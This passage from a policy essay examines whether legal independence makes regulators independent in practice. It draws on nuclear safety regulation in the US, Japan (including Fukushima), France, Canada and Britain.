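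Ennser-Jedenastik's explanation is that politicians who can no longer give a regulator orders try to put someone they trust in charge. He found that the odds of having government ties were almost three times as high for chief executives as for other senior appointees, which he reads as further evidence that politicians want control. This difference could equally mean that the top job is the best reward for a loyal supporter.

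Party membership does not prove that an official obeys a minister, either. Causation might also run the other way, because countries where parties routinely fill public jobs have more need to advertise their regulators' independence. Ennser-Jedenastik partly answers this second objection by showing that the pattern also holds between regulators in the same country.

His findings fit with Hanretty and Koop's better than they first appear to. In related work, Ennser-Jedenastik found that executives with links to opposition parties were at greater risk of losing their posts when their regulator had weak legal independence, but that strong legal independence protected them. Suppose a minister appoints an ally to a secure six-year term and then loses an election. The regulator is now well protected from the new minister, even though it was never very independent of the minister who made the appointment.

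Gilardi found that regulators had more formal independence where parties with different preferences alternated in power, and argued that governments use independent regulators to limit what their successors can do. This makes the method of appointment important for a safety regulator, even though Hanretty and Koop found no statistically significant effect for it.

### The law or the leader?

A regulator's conduct may depend less on its statute than on who runs it. In *Legal independence vs. leaders' reputation*, Tomic (2018) studied three ethics commissions that police politicians' conflicts of interest in Serbia and Macedonia (now North Macedonia). He scored their statutes on Gilardi's index and then examined how they treated senior politicians. He considered a commission vigorous if it opened cases promptly and sought the maximum penalty, and independent if it was equally tough on government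 and opposition.

| Commission | Formal score | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia's conflict of interest committee, 2005–09 | 0.68 | Vigorous in all its major cases, though there were fewer than ten |
| Serbia's Anticorruption Agency, 2010–12 | 0.79 | Mixed, with its four harshest actions all against the opposition |
| Macedonia's anticorruption commission, first board, 2003–07 | 0.38 | Vigorous in nearly every case, mostly against ruling politicians |
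| Macedonia's anticorruption commission, later boards, 2007–12 | 0.38 | Increasingly lenient towards ruling politicians |

The ranking is nearly the reverse of what the scores predict. In both countries, the regulators' conduct changed when new leaders arrived. Tomic attributes the courage of Macedonia's first board to the way it built public support. The board made an average of 4.6 forceful public statements a month, compared with 2.4 under its successors, and he argues that its popularity made it risky for politicians to retaliate.

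Reputation can plausibly protect a regulator, but Tomic's evidence does not separate the effects of leadership from those of law as cleanly as he suggests. Macedonia's parliament chose the commissioners without outside nominations, so the second board may have been quieter because politicians wanted a quieter board. In that case, weak legal protection affected the regulator's behavior by letting politicians choose compliant leaders. Legislators also made the commissioners' terms renewable during the second board's time in office, which gave the commissioners a new reason to please parliament.

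The Serbian case is stronger evidence for Tomic. Courts, journalists' associations and other outside bodies helped to nominate the agency's board, and only the board could elect or dismiss the director. The director had about as much protection as a statute can offer, and so could have acted independently, but still chose to go easier on the government.

### Which regulators get independence?

Governments choose which regulators to protect, which complicates every comparison above. Gilardi found that regulators of telecoms and electricity had, on average, about twice as much formal independence as regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment. He attributes this mainly to governments' need to attract investment. A company that has built a power grid cannot take it away if the rules change, so a government that wants the grid built must make its promises believable, and an independent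 regulator helps it do so.

A government that grants independence to attract investment also has a reason to leave the regulator alone afterwards. The desire for investment may therefore explain both the strong statute and the regulator's independent behaviour, in which case Hanretty and Koop's estimate would overstate the statute's effect. The estimate could also be too low, because governments with a reputation for meddling need the strongest guarantees, and this would make the guarantees look less effective than they are. These studies mostly compare regulators at one point or average them over many years, so they cannot settle which bias is larger. Studies that followed regulators before and after a change in their statutes would do better, especially since ministers' behaviour changes over time. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes national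 politicians in Europe politicising regulators after delegating powers to them.

The choice of sectors limits the findings too. The big European samples cover competition, finance, energy markets, telecoms, medicines, food and the environment, but not nuclear safety, aviation safety or offshore drilling. Investors in a new telecoms market want an independent regulator because it protects them from the former state monopoly. Firms that face a safety regulator have less reason to defend its independence, since its main power over them is to refuse them approval. A minister who pressures a safety regulator may therefore meet less resistance from business than one who pressures a telecoms regulator.

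Governments do have another motive for leaving safety regulators alone, which is to let someone else take the blame when things go wrong. Gilardi mentions this as a possible reason why some regulators outside the economic sectors have strong protection. Sweden's medicines regulator, for example, scored 0.69, while Spain's electricity regulator scored 0.44.

Studies conflict on whether independence also leads to better regulation. Tomic cites work by Guidi, who found that EU competition authorities with greater legal independence did not necessarily produce better outcomes. Guidi judged outcomes by foreign direct investment and consumer prices, which both depend on much besides competition policy. Tomic also cites a later study by Koop and Hanretty that linked legal independence to better results in competition policy. Guidi's two measures have no obvious equivalent in safety, where success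 often means that accidents do not happen.

### Legal personality by itself

Surveys of public agencies come closer to the question of legal form. According to Hanretty and Koop's summary, Verhoest and colleagues concluded in a 2010 study of Norwegian, Irish and Flemish agencies that an agency's structural design affected its independence in practice, as did its size, its political prominence and the country's administrative tradition. But structural design is broader than legal personality, so this conclusion doesn't provide an estimate of what personality adds. Research of this kind also relies heavily on reports from senior managers about their own autonomy, and they may feel autonomous simply because they agree with the minister.

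Hanretty and Koop also cite Egeberg and Trondal, who found in 2009 that Norwegian agencies paid less attention to political signals than ministerial departments did. Norway's agencies are usually legally part of the state, so moving officials out of a ministry seems to give them some distance from politicians even without separate legal personality. Part of the difference must come from the work itself, since a ministry official's job is to advise the minister.

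A cleaner test would compare regulators that have the same protections and differ only in whether they have legal personality. France comes close, because its 2017 law bars members of independent authorities from taking instructions whether or not the authority is a legal person. Researchers could count how often each kind of authority gets a new head after a change of government, and how many of its members have ties to the governing party. They would still have to account for how parliament decides which authorities get legal personality. If it gives legal personality to the authorities it most wants to protect, those authorities may turn out more independent even if legal personality itself has no effect.

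## What went wrong when the same authority promoted and regulated nuclear power?

Officials who both promoted and regulated nuclear power tended to put off safety questions that might slow its growth. In the United States, one commission did both jobs from 1954 until 1975. In Japan, the safety agency was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power when three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down in 2011.

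### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three tasks: continuing its weapons programme, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from the hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later inherited the third task, concludes in its history *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962* that a single agency could not combine them. The NRC exists because of that view, but the events described in the history support it.

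In the early years, the AEC was keener on nuclear power than the industry was. Utilities doubted that reactors would pay off, so the AEC offered them subsidies, free research in its laboratories and free loans of nuclear fuel for seven years. One of its commissioners, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the technology before it got started. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, was even more impatient. In 1956, a bill that would have made the AEC itself build six pilot plants narrowly failed. The pressure to regulate reactors lightly came mainly from the government's own ambitions, so this was not regulatory capture in the usual sense.

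The same year, a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to show that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still considering the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony.

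The AEC's staff were more optimistic than the panel because the utilities had promised to run further tests. The commissioners voted three to one to approve construction. Harold Vance, who voted in favor, admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said waiting might delay "a very important program". When the governor of Michigan asked for the panel's report, the AEC refused.

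The AEC argued that this was only a permit to build, and that the utilities would have to answer the safety questions before they could operate the plant. But refusing an operating licence is harder once a company has spent money on a reactor. The plant opened, and some of its fuel melted in 1966, though without a serious release of radiation.

The Joint Committee's staff advised against separating promotion from regulation, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit specialists. Congress chose a milder remedy in 1957. It made the expert panel a statutory body, ordered publication of the panel's reports on licensing cases, and required public hearings on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because the same bill gave reactor owners government-backed accident insurance, which the AEC badly wanted.

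### The dispute over emergency cooling

Reactor orders boomed in the late 1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent. The new reactors were also much larger than any in operation. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that if the core of such a reactor melted, the containment building might not hold. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks.

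Nobody had tested such a system realistically. The AEC had planned to do so at a test reactor in Idaho, but it moved money from this and other safety research to the breeder programme, despite complaints from its regulatory staff and the expert panel.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho finally ran small preliminary tests. They heated a model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break. The model was too crude to prove that real emergency cooling systems would fail, but the results cast doubt on the computer calculations behind those systems, and the industry had little else to rely on.

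The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and withheld information about them even from the Joint Committee, which by law it had to keep "fully and currently informed". In June 1971, before a task force had finished studying the problem, the commissioners adopted interim standards for emergency cooling. That month the AEC also cancelled funding for experiments at its Oak Ridge laboratory in which fuel rods had swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the peak the new standards allowed. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account written at the time and sympathetic to the critics, the laboratory's head of nuclear safety research wrote that he was "astounded".

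The critics say the standards were lenient enough for every reactor already running or awaiting a licence to meet, whereas the NRC's historians point out that some would have had to run at lower power. Both agree that the AEC wanted to settle the question without delaying licences or endangering political support for the breeder.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the standards. When its members visited Oak Ridge, they found that the AEC's own scientists largely shared their doubts. The AEC then held public hearings that took up 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and the final rule made small but important changes to the standards. The AEC had the expertise to recognize the problem, since it employed the people who had found it, but officials committed to building reactors decided which experiments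 to fund and who would see the results.

A new chairman, James Schlesinger, tried to change the AEC from within. In October 1971 he told industry leaders that the agency would no longer fight their political battles and would act as a referee. Environmentalists welcomed the speech, but the disputes continued, and critics kept comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse.

Congress finally acted partly out of a wish for more nuclear power. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked for a new agency that could license plants faster. As Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in *Atomic Fission*, President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the following January the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the AEC's development work and the NRC took over safety. Congress separated the two tasks without changing the regulator's legal form,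 and neither successor was a corporation.

### Japan's two regulators

Japan partly separated promotion from regulation in 1978, after a nuclear-powered ship, the *Mutsu*, leaked radiation. It moved responsibility for safety from its atomic energy commission to a new Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC). The NSC's five members wrote safety guidelines, advised the prime minister and checked ministries' licensing reviews, but they could not give orders to power companies.

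In 2001 Japan's government set up the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) to license and inspect power reactors. It attached NISA to the energy agency of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. METI moved its career officials to a new post every few years, so someone who inspected reactors might be promoting them two years later. An official who antagonised the energy agency could be antagonising a future boss. The Court of Justice objected to similar power over the official who ran Austria's data protection commission. Rotation also meant that few people stayed at NISA long enough to know reactors as well as the operators did.

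Some METI officials later took jobs with the power companies, a practice the Japanese call *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In 2011 METI counted 68 former officials who had joined power companies over the previous fifty years. One of them, Toru Ishida, had headed the energy agency. Within months of leaving METI, he became an adviser to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi. The prospect of such jobs gave officials a reason to stay on good terms with the utilities, though the count does not link any retirement to a particular decision.

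NISA sometimes promoted nuclear power itself. In 2007 it asked the utility Chubu Electric to arrange for local people to ask favourable questions at a public meeting about using plutonium fuel. The company disclosed this in 2011.

One part of Japan's safety system, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, did have separate legal personality. Founded in 2003, it had its own specialist staff, who carried out inspections and technical studies for NISA. But METI's minister appointed its head, and it could not give orders to utilities. It could report a danger to NISA, but NISA could choose not to act.

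### The tsunami estimates

After the accident, Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), the first independent commission in its history. NAIIC had the legal power to demand documents, interviewed more than 1,100 people, and reported in July 2012. It called the disaster "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Much of its case rests on how the three handled warnings about tsunamis.

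| Date | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A government research body warned that a major tsunami-causing earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima | TEPCO relied on a civil engineering society's method, which gave a maximum wave of 5.7 metres |
| 2006 | A study by NISA and the incorporated safety organisation, with utilities attending, found that a 14-metre tsunami could cut all power at reactor 5 | NISA raised the danger with the utilities orally, but issued no order |
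| 2008 | TEPCO applied the 2002 warning to its plant and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres | TEPCO asked the engineering society to study the matter and did not tell NISA |
| 2009 | A geologist on an official panel raised the great tsunami of the year 869, and TEPCO later told NISA that a repeat might reach about 9 metres | NISA accepted TEPCO's interim earthquake review and left tsunamis for the final one |
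| 7 March 2011 | TEPCO told NISA about the 15.7-metre estimate | The tsunami struck four days later |

The water reached about 15 metres above sea level in places. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was at 10 metres.

TEPCO bears much of the blame, since NISA could hardly act on an estimate it had not seen. But the 2006 finding, which did not depend on any forecast, showed that the plant could lose power if water reached the level of the buildings, and NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk. NISA also let TEPCO delay its safety review under new earthquake guidelines. The review was originally due by June 2009, and TEPCO's internal plans had put it off until January 2016. The engineering society was not neutral either, because utilities paid for its tsunami work and their employees sat on the committee.

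A serious objection is that ordering a sea wall might not have helped. Japan's Supreme Court accepted this in June 2022, when it held the state not liable to people displaced by the accident. The majority reasoned that a wall based on the 2002 warning would probably not have kept out the much larger tsunami that came. One judge dissented, arguing that the state could also have required watertight buildings. The dissent is more persuasive on what a competent regulator would have done, because the 2006 study had identified flooded electrical equipment as the weak point, and that equipment could be protected more cheaply than by building a wall around the whole site.

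### Prolonged loss of power

A reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel even after it shuts down. If the grid fails, diesel generators take over. If the generators fail too, it is called a station blackout. In 1988 the NRC required American plants to be able to survive one for a set period, commonly four or eight hours.

In its 1990 design guidelines, Japan's NSC told companies that they need not consider a long blackout (in practice, more than about 30 minutes), because they could expect to repair the power lines or the generators. An NSC working group reconsidered this from 1991 to 1993, with staff from TEPCO and Kansai Electric taking part. NAIIC, which had to use its legal powers to get the evidence, found that officials had told the utilities they didn't need to plan for a blackout and had then asked them to write the justification. The working group concluded that a long blackout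 was very unlikely in Japan. The NSC did not change the guideline, and it did not publish the group's report until after the accident.

Japan had another chance to prepare after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the NRC ordered American plants to plan for explosions and fires that disabled large parts of a site, including by having portable equipment to cool reactors without normal power. NISA officials learned of these measures from the NRC but did not tell the utilities. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed the measures on and TEPCO had acted on them.

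In March 2011 the earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami flooded most of its generators and switchgear. Outside power did not return for about nine days. An American-style requirement to cope for eight hours without power would not have been enough, but it would have obliged TEPCO to plan for the failure of its generators. Reactors 5 and 6 survived because one generator at reactor 6 kept working and the operators used it to power both.

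The blackout guideline is evidence that NISA's place inside METI was not the only cause of the failure. NISA did not exist in 1993, and the NSC was outside METI. But the NSC's secretariat came from the Science and Technology Agency, which ran much of Japan's nuclear research, including its breeder programme. Staff from an agency that promoted nuclear power therefore prepared the decisions of commissioners who were formally separate from it.

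### Was it capture?

NAIIC found that the regulators' lack of expertise had led to their capture, since the companies understood the plants better than the inspectors did. It also found that TEPCO had fought new rules through the utilities' trade association because it feared that the rules would interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

The evidence goes a fair way towards meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. Japanese law supplies a standard, since it allowed the government to license a reactor only if the plant posed no obstacle to preventing disasters. NAIIC also documented what the industry wanted and how it lobbied. The blackout decision is the stronger of the two cases, because the utilities are on record as helping to write the reasons for a rule that suited them. But the officials who asked for that help had apparently already made up their minds. They may have believed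 the plants were safe as firmly as the companies did, in which case the lobbying mattered less. In the tsunami case, TEPCO concealed its highest estimate by staying silent about it, which can mislead an honest regulator too.

Other inquiries put less weight on collusion. The cabinet's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations judged in *Wrap-up and Recommendations* that both NISA and TEPCO had not prepared enough for tsunamis and severe accidents, which fits complacency as well as capture. In its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), TEPCO described a "negative spiral" in its own preparations, in which managers assumed they had already made the plants safe.

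Ten years after the accident, a private inquiry, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, criticised what it called "homework style" regulation. The regulator lists the events it can anticipate and sets strict requirements for them. The operator treats meeting those requirements as the goal and believes it has achieved safety. This helps to explain why a 5.7-metre tsunami estimate could be treated as sufficient for years. It explains less about the blackout guideline, because the companies helped to decide what that guideline would require.

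NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed the Fukushima accident on Japanese culture, including obedience and reluctance to question authority. Culture is a weak explanation, because other Japanese utilities did better. Tohoku Electric had built its Onagawa plant nearly 15 metres above sea level, and the plant survived a tsunami of about 13 metres on the same day. At the Tokai plant, the operator had recently raised a wall around the seawater pumps, and the wall kept enough pumps working to cool the reactor.

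These plants also had the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi, so NISA's position inside METI cannot explain why TEPCO prepared worse than its neighbours. It can help explain why NISA left the choice to each company. A shortage of money explains little, because it would have cost NISA almost nothing to put its 2006 warning in writing and set a deadline. Weak expertise was a problem, but METI made it worse by rotating staff, so it is hard to treat as an alternative to the institutional explanation. The most plausible account is that METI's structure produced officials with little expertise and little reason to press the utilities, and that the utilities took advantage of this.

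### "Effective separation" in international law

The main international rule on separating nuclear regulation from promotion predates the Fukushima accident. It is in the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which states adopted eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. Under Article 8(2), each country must act to secure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Article 8(1) also requires the regulator to have adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The convention had 95 parties in April 2024, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA 2024).

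The word "functions" is broad enough for a government to argue that two offices in the same ministry have separate functions. The convention relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties for those that fall short. Japan sat on the committee that drafted the text and joined the convention, yet it later put NISA inside METI.

The IAEA's safety standards are more detailed. The agency's current general requirements for governments and regulators, published in 2016, call for a regulator that is "effectively independent" in its safety decisions and functionally separate from bodies that could unduly influence it. They also bar governments from giving the regulator duties that conflict with safety. The standards bind only countries that adopt them or receive the IAEA's help, and their value depends on how well people apply them. In 2007 an IAEA review team using an earlier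 version judged NISA effectively independent of METI's energy agency, but suggested that Japanese law could make this clearer.

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) turned similar principles into binding law. Its 2014 directive, which strengthened a 2009 one after Fukushima, requires each member state's nuclear regulator to:

- be functionally separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, and neither seek nor take instructions from one;
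- have its own budget allocation and responsibility for spending it;
- employ enough qualified staff;
- have procedures for dealing with conflicts of interest;
- publish safety information without another body's clearance, unless this would endanger an overriding interest such as security.

If these rules had applied in Japan before 2011, NISA could not have been placed under the energy agency. But they don't specify who appoints or dismisses the regulator's head, and they prohibit instructions only from bodies concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy.

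None of the three sets of rules requires separate legal personality. A government could comply by placing the regulator under a different ministry, so long as the regulator had the necessary powers, money and staff. Japan chose a different ministry in 2012, when it attached a new regulator to the environment ministry. A statutory corporation has separate legal personality but would still break the Euratom rules if it took orders from the energy minister.

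## How independent have nuclear regulators been since separation, with and without legal personality?

Nuclear regulators without legal personality have stopped reactors, refused a restart and forced expensive repairs on a company their own government owned. Canada's regulator has legal personality, but the government still dismissed its president in 2008. Britain and India have since changed their regulators' legal status, but neither change isolates the effect of legal personality, and five countries are too few to measure it.

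### France: costly decisions against a state company

Until 2006, France's nuclear inspectors worked in a directorate that answered to ministers. That June, parliament replaced it with the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), an independent administrative authority without legal personality. Five commissioners ran it for six-year terms. The president of the republic chose three of them, including the chair, and the heads of the two houses of parliament chose one each. Nobody could serve twice, so commissioners did not risk losing reappointment if they refused an operator. ASN was least independent in its funding, which came from the state budget that the government proposes each year.

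The most important company ASN regulated was EDF, which runs all of France's power reactors. The state owned more than 80 per cent of EDF for most of ASN's existence and has owned all of it since 2023, so the government loses money when the regulator stops a plant. In September 2017 ASN ordered EDF to shut all four reactors at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, because an earthquake might breach a canal embankment and flood the site. EDF had to strengthen the embankment before it could restart them.

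A dispute over the new reactor at Flamanville cost far more. Eight welds in the main steam pipes fell short of the promised quality and were hard to reach because they were where the pipes pass through the containment building. EDF asked to start the reactor first and repair the welds in 2024, but ASN refused in June 2019. That October, EDF raised its construction cost estimate by €1.5 billion, to €12.4 billion, and put off loading fuel until the end of 2022.

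ASN was more accommodating about the same reactor's pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the core. Parts of the vessel contained too much carbon, which makes steel less tough. By the time ASN announced the problem in 2015, the builders had already installed the vessel. ASN did insist on a long programme of tests on similar parts, but in 2018 it allowed EDF to use the vessel on condition that EDF carried out extra inspections and replaced the lid. Critics said that the installation had left ASN with little choice. America's Atomic Energy Commission had created the same difficulty for itself when it let utilities build a reactor near Detroit before they had answered its safety questions.

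ASN took much of its technical advice from the IRSN, a separate institute with legal personality and about 1,700 staff, supervised by several ministries. In 2023 the government proposed merging the two, partly to speed up decisions on the new reactors it was planning. The National Assembly rejected the merger that year, but parliament approved it in 2024. The merger abolished the IRSN despite its legal personality. The combined authority (ASNR), which like ASN has no legal personality, started work in January 2025.

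Many of the IRSN's staff opposed its merger with ASN. The IRSN used to publish its own opinions, so outsiders could see when ASN departed from its experts' advice. In a single organisation, a commissioner who wants a particular answer can talk to the experts before they have written anything down. But the ministries that used to supervise the experts no longer do. The merger is less than two years old, so it is too early to tell which of these changes matters more.

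### Japan: a regulator under the Environment Ministry

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced the two bodies that had failed before Fukushima. It is an external agency of the Environment Ministry and legally part of the state. Katsuta and Suzuki explain in *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* that the law lets the NRA use its powers without supervision from above. A "no-return rule" bars its officials from moving to a government office that promotes nuclear power, a move that was routine for inspectors at the old agency, NISA. The NRA holds its meetings in public, and prospective commissioners must declare any donations they have received from the industry.

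The political scientist Florentine Koppenborg makes the strongest case for the NRA's independence in *Japan's nuclear disaster and the politics of safety governance* (2023). Koppenborg argues that the NRA resisted capture and imposed rules from the top down, whereas utilities had helped to shape them before the reforms that followed the accident. The new rules raised the utilities' safety costs directly. The NRA also raised their costs indirectly by extending emergency planning to about 30 kilometres around each plant, which gave many more communities a reason to object. Opponents took restarts to court, and the rising costs split the alliance of companies, officials and politicians that had supported nuclear power.

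The figures fit this account. Under the old rules, already licensed plants did not have to meet newer standards. The NRA's July 2013 standards applied to existing plants too, and the 49 reactors outside Fukushima Daiichi had to pass a review before restarting. By July 2016, according to a newspaper survey that Katsuta and Suzuki cite, utilities had incurred about $33 billion in compliance costs and decided to close six older or smaller plants. By January 2017, the NRA had approved ten reactors, but only five had restarted.

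But high costs do not prove independence. In one poll, the share of Japanese who considered nuclear power necessary fell from 49.1 per cent in 2010 to 15.7 per cent in 2011, so even a compliant regulator would have had to tighten the rules. Judges caused some of the delay. A court suspended two reactors that the NRA had approved, which suggests that the judge wanted more caution than the regulator did.

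The NRA's later decisions are better evidence of its independence, because by then the government wanted reactors restarted. The 2013 standards required each plant to build a backup control facility that could survive a terrorist attack. The NRA had already relaxed the deadline once, but when the utilities said in April 2019 that they would be late again, it refused to give them more time. In March 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a working reactor at Sendai solely because its backup facility was unfinished.

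The NRA's toughest decision was to refuse the restart of Tsuruga 2, a reactor on the Sea of Japan coast. Its owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, applied to restart it in 2015. In 2020 the NRA found that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its application, and it later suspended the review. The NRA formally refused the restart in November 2024 because the company could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor building. Tsuruga 2 was the first reactor to fail a review under the 2013 standards.

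The refusal is good evidence that the NRA can say no, but this was a fairly easy case. The rule against building on active faults is clear, and the company had damaged its own credibility. The review also took nine years, which could be seen as patience or criticized as repeatedly giving the company another chance.

### The case against the NRA

Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018), in *Examining Regulatory Capture*, dismiss the creation of the NRA as "cosmetic changes". Kurokawa had chaired the parliamentary inquiry into Fukushima, so his opinion deserves attention, but the evidence given for it is thin. It includes conversations with unnamed experts and a 2016 IAEA review, which found that Japanese law gave inspectors too little freedom to go where they wanted. That was a serious weakness, but it concerned the inspectors' powers rather than who influenced them, and Japan introduced a new inspection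 system in 2020. Kurokawa and Ninomiya's stronger criticism is that parliament had barely monitored the new regulator.

Better evidence for the critics came later. The 2012 reforms limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20. In 2022 the government wanted to let some run longer by not counting the years they had spent shut down. Officials from the NRA's secretariat met privately several times with officials from METI, the economy ministry, before the commissioners had discussed the subject.

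On 13 February 2023 the NRA's commissioners approved new rules for ageing reactors by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against, saying that no new scientific finding had prompted the change and that it did not make reactors safer. One of the four who voted in favour complained that an outside deadline had rushed the commissioners. Parliament then moved the limit on operating life into a law that METI administers, and left the NRA to check each reactor's condition after 30 years and at least every ten years after that.

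In its defence, the NRA argues that how long a country uses its reactors is a matter of energy policy, and that a regulator should decide only whether each one is safe. This is reasonable, and the NRA had taken the same position in 2020, before the government asked for the change. The procedure is harder to defend, because a regulator that controlled its own timetable would not have needed a split vote on something this important.

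Critics also point to the NRA's staff. Most of its original employees came from NISA, and in 2022 officials who had started their careers at METI held the top three posts in its secretariat. The no-return rule removes the prospect of promotion at METI, which NISA's inspectors had, but it cannot change what these officials learned to regard as normal. Still, the same secretariat prepared the refusal of Tsuruga 2, so an official's former employer does not reliably predict individual decisions.

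The government can probably influence the regulator most reliably through appointments. The prime minister chooses the commissioners with parliament's consent, and they can serve more than one term. In 2014 the seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki, whose strictness had annoyed the utilities, left when his term ended. Satoru Tanaka, a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry, became one of two new commissioners that year. The law required candidates to declare such payments, but parliament can still approve a candidate who has received them.

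### Canada: the dismissal of Linda Keen

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission is a body corporate, although it acts as an agent of the Crown. In 2007 its minister, Gary Lunn, was also responsible for Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that ran a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. The reactor produced more than half of the world's medical isotopes, radioactive materials that doctors use to diagnose and treat patients.

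The Federal Court's *Linda Keen v. Attorney General of Canada* (2009) describes what happened. AECL's licence required it to connect two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply, to keep water flowing if an earthquake cut off the electricity. During a routine shutdown in November 2007, it emerged that neither was connected. AECL proposed to restart with one pump connected. The Commission replied that this would mean changing the licence, and that AECL would have to present a safety case for the change at a hearing. AECL dropped the idea on 2 December and revived it on 7 December.

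| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2007 | Lunn asked the Commission's president, Linda Keen, to hold a hearing at once. She said she was waiting for AECL's application |
| 9 December | AECL said it could supply the information by 13 December |
| 10 December | The cabinet drew up a directive telling the Commission to take account of patients who depended on isotopes |
| 11 December | Keen received the directive at 11 am. That afternoon the government introduced a bill to reopen the reactor |
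| 12 December | The bill became law, allowing AECL to run the reactor for 120 days despite its licence |
| 27 December | Lunn wrote to Keen that he was considering recommending her removal as president |
| 15 January 2008 | The cabinet removed her as president but left her a member of the Commission |

The law allowed the cabinet to issue only directives "of general application" on broad policy. This directive never mentioned Chalk River, but everyone involved knew it was about the reactor there. Limiting a minister to general directions therefore protects a regulator less than it appears to when the industry has only one important plant.

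The government had a serious argument. According to World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator*, it said that the shutdown threatened people's health and that Keen had ignored the Commission's power to act on its own initiative. The Commission could have amended the licence without an application, but Keen answered that the law required operators to keep to their licences in all circumstances. Her argument about the safety case was stronger, because the Commission could hardly judge the risk of running on one pump without AECL's analysis, and AECL had asked for until 13 December to provide it.

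Parliament's decision to reopen the reactor is easier to defend than Keen's dismissal. Elected politicians publicly weighed two health risks, took responsibility for the choice and limited it to 120 days. The decision also shows that the Commission's power over licences had real effect, since a minister in charge of an ordinary ministry unit could have approved the restart without going to Parliament. The dismissal did not help patients, because the reactor was already free to run, but it showed later presidents that they might lose their jobs for a similar refusal. Keen's replacement was Michael Binder, whom Physics World's *Canada replaces nuclear-safety chief* (2008) describes as a senior civil servant.

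Keen challenged her removal and lost in April 2009. The Commission's founding law allowed the government to remove a permanent member only for cause, but did not specify how secure the president's post was. Under Canadian law, public officials serve "during pleasure" unless a statute or the terms of appointment provide otherwise, and the document appointing Keen used those words for the presidency. An earlier case about the vice-chairman of an immigration board had been decided on almost identical wording. The Federal Court concluded that the cabinet could remove her as president once it had given her notice and a chance to respond.

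Keen's lawyers also relied on the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but the judge found no real help in it because nobody had shown him a provision about the tenure of a regulator's president. He wrote that if Keen had held the presidency during good behaviour, the government's treatment of her would have been unfair. The outcome therefore depended on a gap in the founding statute that one more sentence could have filled. The Commission's legal personality played no part in the judge's reasoning.

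Keen later told a parliamentary committee that the head of Canada's nuclear regulator was now "a political appointee" who served at the government's pleasure. The judgment confirmed a weakness that had been in the law from the start.

It is hard to tell whether the dismissal made the Commission more timid. It still makes demands that cost operators money. In July 2021, after inspections at the Bruce plant found more hydrogen in some reactor tubes than the licence allowed, the Commission ordered several operators to get its permission before restarting reactors after certain shutdowns. Evidence of orders that Keen's successors considered and then dropped would settle the matter, but regulators rarely keep records of those.

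### Britain: from one corporation to another

Britain's nuclear inspectorate spent decades inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It became an HSE agency called the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in 2011 and a separate public corporation on 1 April 2014, under the Energy Act 2013. Like France and Japan, Britain does not offer a comparison of the same inspectors before and after they gained legal personality, because HSE was itself a statutory corporation. The inspectors moved from a large corporation with many duties to a small one responsible for a single industry, and they had been outside the energy ministry since 1975.

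Ministers wanted the change to let the regulator recruit, pay and organise scarce specialists more flexibly, because companies were planning new reactors and competing for the same engineers. They also wanted a single regulator for nuclear safety, security and transport, and one that was more visibly accountable. These are mostly practical benefits that legal personality can plausibly bring. The government did not present the change as a way to protect the regulator from political interference.

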